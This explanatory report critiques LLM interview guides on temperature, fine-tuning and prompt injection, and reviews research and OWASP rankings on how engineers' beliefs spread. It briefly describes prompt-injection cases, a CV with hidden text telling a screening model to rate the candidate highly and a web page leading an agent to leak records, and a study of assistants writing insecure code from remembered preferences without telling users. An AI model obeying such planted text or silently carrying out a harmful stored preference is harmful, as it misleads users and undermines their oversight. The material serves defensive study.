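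The guide's next cue is to ask why a model's output might be inconsistent even at a fixed temperature. This is a good question, but the guide doesn't include an answer, so a recruiter without technical training would have trouble scoring the reply.

The strong answer also recommends a temperature of 0 or 0.1 for facts and code. Claude Opus 4.7 began to reject both settings in the month the guide came out.

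#### How the threshold can reward a mistake

Suppose the shop's recruiter asks five questions and gives a 4 to every answer that matches the guide. A candidate who has memorized the guide averages 4.0 and gets an offer. A better-informed candidate matches it on three questions but disputes the printed answer on the other two, and the recruiter gives those a 2. The average is:

(3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 3.2

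The better engineer misses the threshold. In an interview with 20 questions, the same two disputes would lower the average only to 3.8, so short interviews carry the greater risk. (These scores are invented. A recruiter who asked the candidate to explain might well give both disputed answers a 5.)

Taggd wrote its guide for candidates as well as recruiters, so candidates can easily memorize the answers. One question is about a time when the candidate greatly improved a model. The strong answer describes a complete project, in which the share of departing business customers that the model caught rose from 61% to 84%. The guide also treats naming two statistical tests, PSI and the KS-test, as a sign of "real production experience", but the sample answer just above that advice names both. A high score may therefore show only that the candidate has read the guide.

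### Question banks

Candidates also learn from lists of practice questions, though these rarely come with a scoring scale. InterviewBit's *Generative AI Interview Questions and Answers You Must Prepare for 2026* (2026) teaches that temperatures of 0.1 to 0.3 produce "deterministic and factual responses". Both adjectives are wrong, because output still varies at 0.1 and can be false at any temperature.

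InterviewBit illustrates step-by-step prompting by asking how much six books cost if three cost $30. The ordinary prompt and the step-by-step prompt both get the answer $60, so the guide unintentionally shows how little one example proves. InterviewBit is more careful about LLM judges, warning that they can be biased and need calibration. It also advises engineers to treat prompts, retrieved documents and tool outputs as untrusted.

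The shortest answers have no room for caveats. NamasteDev's two-sentence answer to *What is the role of temperature in LLM APIs?* includes the claim that a temperature of zero "makes it deterministic". The page follows the answer with a suggestion to check it against trusted sources.

dev atlas' *AI Fundamentals*, a list of tricky questions, starts from the opposite end by asking why temperature zero still gives different responses. It offers five reasons, and two of them are sound: rounding differences and changes to the model behind a name. It also blames differences between streamed and unstreamed replies, without evidence.

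The other two reasons are wrong. One is that no seed was set. The list recommends setting one for "true reproducibility", but a seed has no effect on greedy decoding. The other is an interaction with top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. Top-p always keeps the most probable token, which is the one greedy decoding picks, so it can't change the result.

#### Better answers, still memorized

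GoodSpace's guide to LLM interviews has some of the most accurate answers. It describes temperature zero as nearly deterministic and correctly attributes the remaining variation to batching and rounding. Its advice on prompt injection is equally careful. It recommends delimiters as helpful but insufficient, and places the real limits on the model's tools. Its example is a CV with white text on a white background that tells the screening model to rate the candidate highly.

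Some answers in the guide are still uncorrected. One calls greedy decoding "deterministic for a fixed input", and the advice on hallucination includes running the model at a low temperature for factual tasks. But GoodSpace's companion guide, *AI Engineer Interview Questions and Answers*, correctly warns that a model at temperature zero will confidently give its most probable wrong answer.

GoodSpace's interview guide accurately and clearly explains that a system prompt has "trained priority, not an enforced privilege boundary". It then tells candidates that this sentence separates a strong answer from a memorized one, but they can memorize the sentence as easily as they could a mistake. The guide also says that mentioning batching impresses interviewers, though it cites no measurement of how much output varies.

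Its best advice is for candidates to run a tokenizer on a few sentences in English and Hindi before an interview and compare the number of tokens. This takes a few minutes, and a candidate who has done it can answer follow-up questions about the result.

Exponent, an interview preparation company, collects questions that candidates report from real interviews. Its *45+ AI Engineer Interview Questions & Answers (2026 Guide)*, which the University of Pennsylvania's careers office republished in June 2026, includes a question that directly tests this kind of thinking. The question, which Exponent attributes to Anthropic, concerns a deployed model that gives confident but wrong answers in high-risk situations. In the suggested answer, the engineer first builds a set of questions with known answers and measures how often the model is both wrong and confident. The engineer then looks for the cause,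 which might be missing facts, poor calibration or a prompt that never tells the model to express doubt. After trying some fixes, the engineer reruns the test and checks that the model hasn't become less helpful.

### Eight texts against six beliefs

The table compares eight of these texts with the evidence in earlier sections. "Right" means the text agrees with the evidence, "half right" means it claims too much or leaves out an important limit, and "wrong" means the evidence contradicts it. "Silent" means the text doesn't discuss the belief.

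The beliefs are:

1. Temperature zero makes output repeatable.
2. A low temperature keeps a model from making things up.
3. Fine-tuning is a good way to give a model facts.
4. Delimiters, filters or rules in the system prompt keep attackers out.
5. Expert roles or "think step by step" make answers more reliable.
6. A model can reliably check its own answers or another model's.

| Text and date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
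|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterviewBit, March 2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Half right | Half right | Right |
| Taggd, April 2026 | Half right | Half right | Right | Half right | Half right | Half right |
| Exponent, June 2026 | Silent | Right | Right | Silent | Silent | Right |
| GoodSpace, LLM guide, undated | Right | Half right | Right | Right | Silent | Right |
| GoodSpace, AI engineer guide, questions 1–10, undated | Right | Right | Right | Half right | Silent | Silent |
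| Trend Micro, undated | Wrong | Wrong | Silent | Half right | Right | Half right |
| dev atlas, undated | Half right | Silent | Silent | Silent | Half right | Half right |
| NamasteDev, undated | Wrong | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

These texts are a convenience sample, so the table can't show how common a belief is among engineers or in teaching material generally. Some of the marks are debatable. For example, NamasteDev's answer would be half right if "it" meant only the choice of token.

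All five "wrong" marks concern temperature. The five texts that discuss fine-tuning as a source of facts all get it right, recommending retrieval for facts and fine-tuning mainly for behaviour. The difference may be that choosing between retrieval and fine-tuning is a standard interview question, which writers answer at length, while temperature often gets a line or two, which is enough to say "deterministic" but too short to explain batch sizes.

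Five of the eight have no date, which makes advice that depends on the model harder to judge. "Think step by step", for example, was excellent advice in 2022 but is much less useful now. Trend Micro's page at least names the reasoning models its advice refers to, o3 and DeepSeek R1, so a reader can tell roughly how old the advice is.

### What the shop could ask instead

The shop's recruiter could keep the guide's questions but score the answers differently. The recruiter could tell the candidate that a colleague wants to lower the bot's temperature to stop it inventing deadlines, and ask how to find out whether that would work, instead of asking how to reduce hallucinations.

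A good candidate would propose running the same questions several times at each of the two settings and deciding in advance what counts as an improvement. The questions would include some that the returns policy doesn't cover. A very good candidate might first ask whether the model still accepts a temperature setting. The shop's current engineer should score candidates' answers, because sound tests vary too much for a recruiter to check them against a list of expected words.

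## How do mistaken beliefs get into deployed systems, and why do they last?

If the shop hires a candidate who learned a mistake from an interview guide, and the mistake ends up in the bot's code, it can affect every customer.

None of the research discussed here follows a single belief about LLMs from a guide into a working product. In *Folklore in Software Engineering*, Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026) found little direct research on how programmers pass on beliefs of any kind. Some students are now studying the subject, and in *A Survey of Programmers' Beliefs* (2026) a blogger asks readers to fill in a questionnaire for them. Existing studies cover the steps separately, and the links between them are inference.

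### Where engineers get their beliefs

*Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) reports a survey sent to about 2,500 Microsoft staff, which asked how far they agreed with 16 claims about software, most of them from published research. The 564 people who replied also ranked what had shaped their views on the two claims they felt most strongly about. Personal experience appeared in 1,033 of at most 1,128 rankings (two per person), or over nine in ten. Peers appeared in 674, mentors or managers in 499, and research papers in 257.

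Devanbu and colleagues warn that people remember striking events better than ordinary ones. An engineer may remember the afternoon when lowering the model's temperature seemed to fix a bizarre answer, and forget the weeks when the setting made no visible difference.

The researchers also compared beliefs with data from two Microsoft projects, an operating system and a web service, each with around 8,000 developers. Developers on the operating system tended to think that teams spread over several locations write worse code, while those on the web service tended to disagree. In both projects, the data showed that location had very little effect on quality, contrary to what the operating system developers tended to believe.

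Popular beliefs were sometimes right. The staff agreed most strongly that code reviews improve software, which research has supported since the 1970s. But they were most sceptical that fixing a defect is riskier than adding a feature, though strong evidence supports that too.

Later studies found a similar mismatch. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (Shrikanth and Menzies, 2019) used data from 37 open-source projects to test ten beliefs about where bugs occur. Only two had strong support. The most popular belief, which 76% of developers had endorsed in an earlier survey, had less support than one that only 30% had endorsed. Many of the beliefs fitted some releases of a project but not later ones, so a developer could have learned a belief when it was true and kept it after it stopped being true.

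*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) checked five older beliefs against the work of 1,356 developers on a training course. It found support for one, that higher quality goes with higher productivity. One of the beliefs without clear support was that a novice needs 5,000 hours to become an expert.

All of this research is about ordinary software. Personal experience is probably an even worse guide to prompts, because the same prompt can produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next.

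Enoiu and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden, who said beliefs spread through code reviews, hallway talk and the first weeks in a new job. One mocked teams that adopt a technology because a famous company's name is "on the box". Deference to a well-known company may also have helped spread the use of delimiters as a defence against prompt injection, since OpenAI helped make an early course that taught it, but nobody has tested this explanation.

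### Copied code and copied prompts

People can pick up a bad practice by copying code, without ever hearing the argument for it. For *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions containing insecure code from the programming help site Stack Overflow. In one, a programmer asks why the web addresses in a file end with stray characters. The code also contains the setting `verify=False`, which turns off the check that a website is genuine. Someone can fix the stray characters and leave that setting in place, and anyone who copies the result gets a program that works but whose connections can be intercepted.

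There is much less evidence about what people believe when they copy. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) surveyed developers about files copied between open-source projects. The researchers asked why developers needed a file and how they chose it, but avoided asking directly why they had copied it, because the question might raise legal and ethical concerns.

Prompts in public code show similar patterns. Liang and colleagues describe PromptSet, a collection of prompts from GitHub, and a later analysis by Mao and others of how such prompts are built. Developers tend to order the parts the same way: a role for the model, instructions, background, the output format and finally examples.

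This is fairly good evidence that role prompts are common in software, but weak evidence that developers add them because of a mistaken belief. A developer may write "You are a friendly travel agent" to set the tone, which roles can do, or may have copied the line from a template without expecting it to do anything. Public repositories also contain many experiments and abandoned projects, so a prompt on GitHub may not be in use.

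### Coding assistants

Engineers can also pick up beliefs from the models themselves. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 145 developers, which found that they use models to look up best practices, among other things.

In *Exploring the Evidence-Based Beliefs of LLM-Based Programming Assistants*, Brown and Cusati (2024) asked five assistants about the 16 Microsoft claims and one new claim. Of the 85 answers, 55 agreed with the claim, and about three-quarters gave no clear evidence. Blackbox AI provided nearly all the evidence, citing 162 sources. Of these, 46 were blog posts, 37 were posts on question-and-answer sites and 31 were academic research.

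The assistants' answers look a lot like the opinions of the Microsoft staff. All five assistants agreed with seven claims, all of which were among the eight that the staff had agreed with most. Three assistants rejected the well-supported claim that fixing defects is riskier than adding features, which was also the claim the staff had agreed with least. The assistants may have learned what programmers commonly say, whether or not research supports it. The comparison can't prove that, since several of the popular claims also have good evidence, and the assistants are now old.

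An assistant can also leave a bad practice in place. Sajadi and colleagues gave their 300 questions to Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models warned about the insecure code 12.6% to 40% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. All three correctly explained the stray characters but didn't mention `verify=False`. When the models did warn, they usually explained the problem more fully than people on Stack Overflow had. Newer models may warn more often.

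#### Preferences an assistant remembers

Many assistants now save notes about a user and apply them in later conversations. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked four assistants to remember that the user preferred some insecure method "for ease of debugging", then requested code in a new session. The share of vulnerable programs rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language.

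With two of the assistants, the researchers also tried putting the same preference in the user's message or the system prompt. The results for Python were:

| Location of the preference | Vulnerable programs (ChatGPT / Gemini) | Vulnerable programs that came with a warning | Replies that mentioned the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 53.0% / 55.0% | 22.0% / 13.9% | 0% / 0% |
| User's message | 61.3% / 62.0% | 67.4% / 57.5% | 56.3% / 57.3% |
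| System prompt | 57.7% / 62.3% | 39.9% / 42.2% | 15.3% / 28.7% |
| Memory | 64.0% / 70.3% | 27.6% / 15.2% | 2.3% / 10.3% |

(The system prompt test had its own baseline, with 50.3% and 54.3% of programs vulnerable.)

The preference made the code worse in all three places, but users were much more likely to find out about it in some than in others. More than half the replies mentioned the preference when it was in the message, but hardly any did when it was in memory. A shortcut that a developer took once while debugging could therefore keep affecting new code without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues also found that stored preferences were hard to overwrite through ordinary use.

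The experiment shows what a bad preference can do, but not how often developers store one. The researchers matched each preference to a weakness in the next task, which is close to a worst case. Two of the four results are already dated, because the researchers tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) in the summer of 2025. They tested Qwen and Grok in the spring of 2026.

Nobody has run the same test with a belief about LLMs. An assistant that remembers "I always set the temperature to zero" might well write that setting into every new project, but this is a guess based on the results for insecure code.

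### What the temperature errors prove

The use of the temperature setting in working software is unusually easy to trace. When newer models began to reject the setting, applications that still sent it failed, and developers posted publicly about the errors.

An error like this proves that the application was sending the setting, but not that anyone had thought about it. The developer might have chosen the value, copied it from an example, or used a library that adds one to every request. Even a deliberate choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since one of those developers wanted only "deterministic-ish" output, which temperature zero roughly provides.

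The changelog entry from Agno, the framework maker, is better evidence because its title gives deterministic output as the reason for the setting. The title also uses the word "honor" for a temperature of zero, which suggests that the framework had previously failed to pass that value to Claude. If so, some users had been relying on a setting that never reached the model.

Counting error reports would also miss applications whose model silently ignores the temperature setting, because nobody has a reason to post about it or remove it. To learn why a product sets the temperature to zero, a researcher would have to find the code change that introduced the setting, read the note that came with it and, ideally, interview the person who made the change.

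### Why weak practices survive

An informal test can easily approve a useless defence. Devanbu and colleagues discuss a formula that critics of medical research use to estimate how many published findings are wrong, and it works just as well for a defence that an engineer tries at a desk. Let *π* be the share of candidate defences that really help, *α* the chance that a useless one passes the test, and *β* the chance that a helpful one fails. The share of adopted defences that are useless is:

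(1 − *π*)*α* / [*π*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *π*)*α*]

Suppose a quarter of the defences the shop's engineer thinks of would help. The engineer tries five attacks against each defence and adopts it if all five fail. But suppose the bot already resists each attack 90% of the time with no defence at all. A useless defence then passes with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even if every helpful defence passes, the share of adopted defences that are useless is:

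(0.75 × 0.59) / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.59) ≈ 64%

Better models make this worse. If the undefended bot resists each attack 99% of the time, a useless defence passes the five-attack test 95% of the time, and 74% of the adopted defences are useless. That is barely better than the 75% the engineer would get by adopting every idea untested. Five failed attacks are evidence for a defence only if some of those attacks succeed without it.

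Once a useless practice is in the code, the software gives little sign that anything is wrong. A misspelled function name usually stops the program with an error, but when the bot ignores the eighteenth rule in its prompt, the customer still gets a fluent reply and the server records a successful request. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) makes the same point about attacks. Most monitoring checks for errors, retries and malformed output, and a model following an attacker's instruction produces none of them.

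Good advice can also go out of date without anyone noticing. An engineer who added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt in 2022 had sound evidence for it. The line causes no error on a model that reasons without being told to. Enoiu and colleagues heard of similar leftovers in ordinary software, where some teams add waiting times to automated tests out of a habit that began when people ran the tests by hand.

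Removing an old line from a prompt takes more effort than leaving it in. Liang and colleagues listed 50 things developers need to know when they change a prompt, and checked 72 tools against the list. The tools did not cover 16 of the 50, including four of the most important. Most developers worked out the answers by hand even when a suitable tool existed. An engineer who inherits forty rules and can't easily tell what each one does has a good reason to leave them all in, especially if a respected colleague wrote them. An interviewee in a study by Enoiu and colleagues described a belief that nobody should touch a very senior developer's code because it was "basically perfect".

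These explanations for why mistaken beliefs last fit the evidence, but they are inferences. None of the studies provides direct evidence of why a team kept a useless line in a prompt.

### Is prompt injection the first risk or the twelfth?

Experts' beliefs can also differ from the records. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) ranks the main security risks for LLM applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose lists many security teams use to set priorities. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in both earlier editions.

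OWASP also compared its experts' votes with a record of incidents for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and could classify 6,639 of them. According to RockCyber, prompt injection ranked twelfth by number of incidents. It stayed first in the overall ranking because the vote counted for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter, as the security company ReversingLabs explains.

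One reading is that the experts are right and the databases miss most injections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. RockCyber instead argues that a vulnerability record typically describes a fixable flaw in one version of a product. Prompt injection often has no faulty version and no fix, so there may be nothing to file.

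People may also classify a prompt injection by the damage it did. If a malicious web page makes an agent leak customer records, they might report it as a data leak. This would fit with Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which names injection as the technique connecting most of the agent incidents it covers. OWASP links injection to six of the ten risks on its separate list for agents.

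The other reading is that experts overrate prompt injection because they hear about it constantly. Many of the voters had presumably seen it at the top of the earlier lists. RockCyber reports that only about 29 people voted, though hundreds contributed to the document. It also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the vote and the incidents, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree moderately or no more than by chance.

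OWASP's explanation is the weakest argument for the first reading. A low count could mean that defences worked, that few attackers tried or that nobody recorded the attacks. RockCyber's explanation is stronger because it identifies a specific reason why the databases would miss injections, but it doesn't show how many they miss. Neither do the experiments in which attackers broke current models, since those measure how easy an attack is, not how often criminals use it. The databases therefore probably undercount injections, but nobody can say whether a complete record would put injection first.

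The vote and the record also differed on misinformation, in the opposite direction. Voters didn't rank it highly, but it is among the most common risks in the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. The shop's engineer might likewise spend a month guarding against malicious reviews while customers read wrong deadlines every day.

### Have corrections changed practice?

Security experts have changed their advice. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM project, told ReversingLabs that when the project's list began, prompt injection felt comparable to SQL injection, a problem that developers could largely prevent by being careful. He now considers it unavoidable. In the 2026 list, OWASP advises teams to assume that an attacker will manipulate the model and to limit what the model can do when that happens. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar warning in December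 2025.

It is much harder to tell whether engineers have followed this advice. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), people downloaded the new list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and the project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. The correction therefore reached many people, but someone can download a list and leave a bot's permissions unchanged. Neither OWASP nor the UK agency appears to have measured what teams did before and after.

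A team can also misunderstand a correction. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees in principle with OWASP's advice to "contain the damage." But he expects many security professionals to respond by adding another approval step or checkpoint in front of the agent, which he thinks won't make it secure.

Model makers can correct mistakes by changing the product, which the others can't do. Some customers will never read about temperature zero in Anthropic's migration guide, but once a model rejects the setting, an application can't use that model until somebody removes the line that sets it. This is the only correction discussed here that is sure to have changed code. It may not have changed anyone's mind, and an engineer who still expects identical replies may look for another setting to produce them.

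The Microsoft survey gives some reason for optimism, since its respondents' strongest shared belief, in code reviews, was also one of the best supported. But that evidence had accumulated over about forty years, and advice about LLMs can become outdated within a year.

To see whether the newer corrections have changed practice, researchers could sample public code for agents from before and after August 2026 and count how many limit the model's tools and how many rely on a warning in the prompt. A change wouldn't prove that OWASP's list had caused it, but no change would suggest that the downloads had little effect.

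The shop can make its beliefs easier to correct by keeping a short note with each setting and each rule in the prompt. For the temperature, the note might read: "Zero, to keep wording similar between runs. Tested on 200 customer questions in March, on the model we used then." When the shop changes models, the engineer can see what to test again. If nobody can explain why a line is there, the engineer can run the tests without it and delete it if nothing gets worse.
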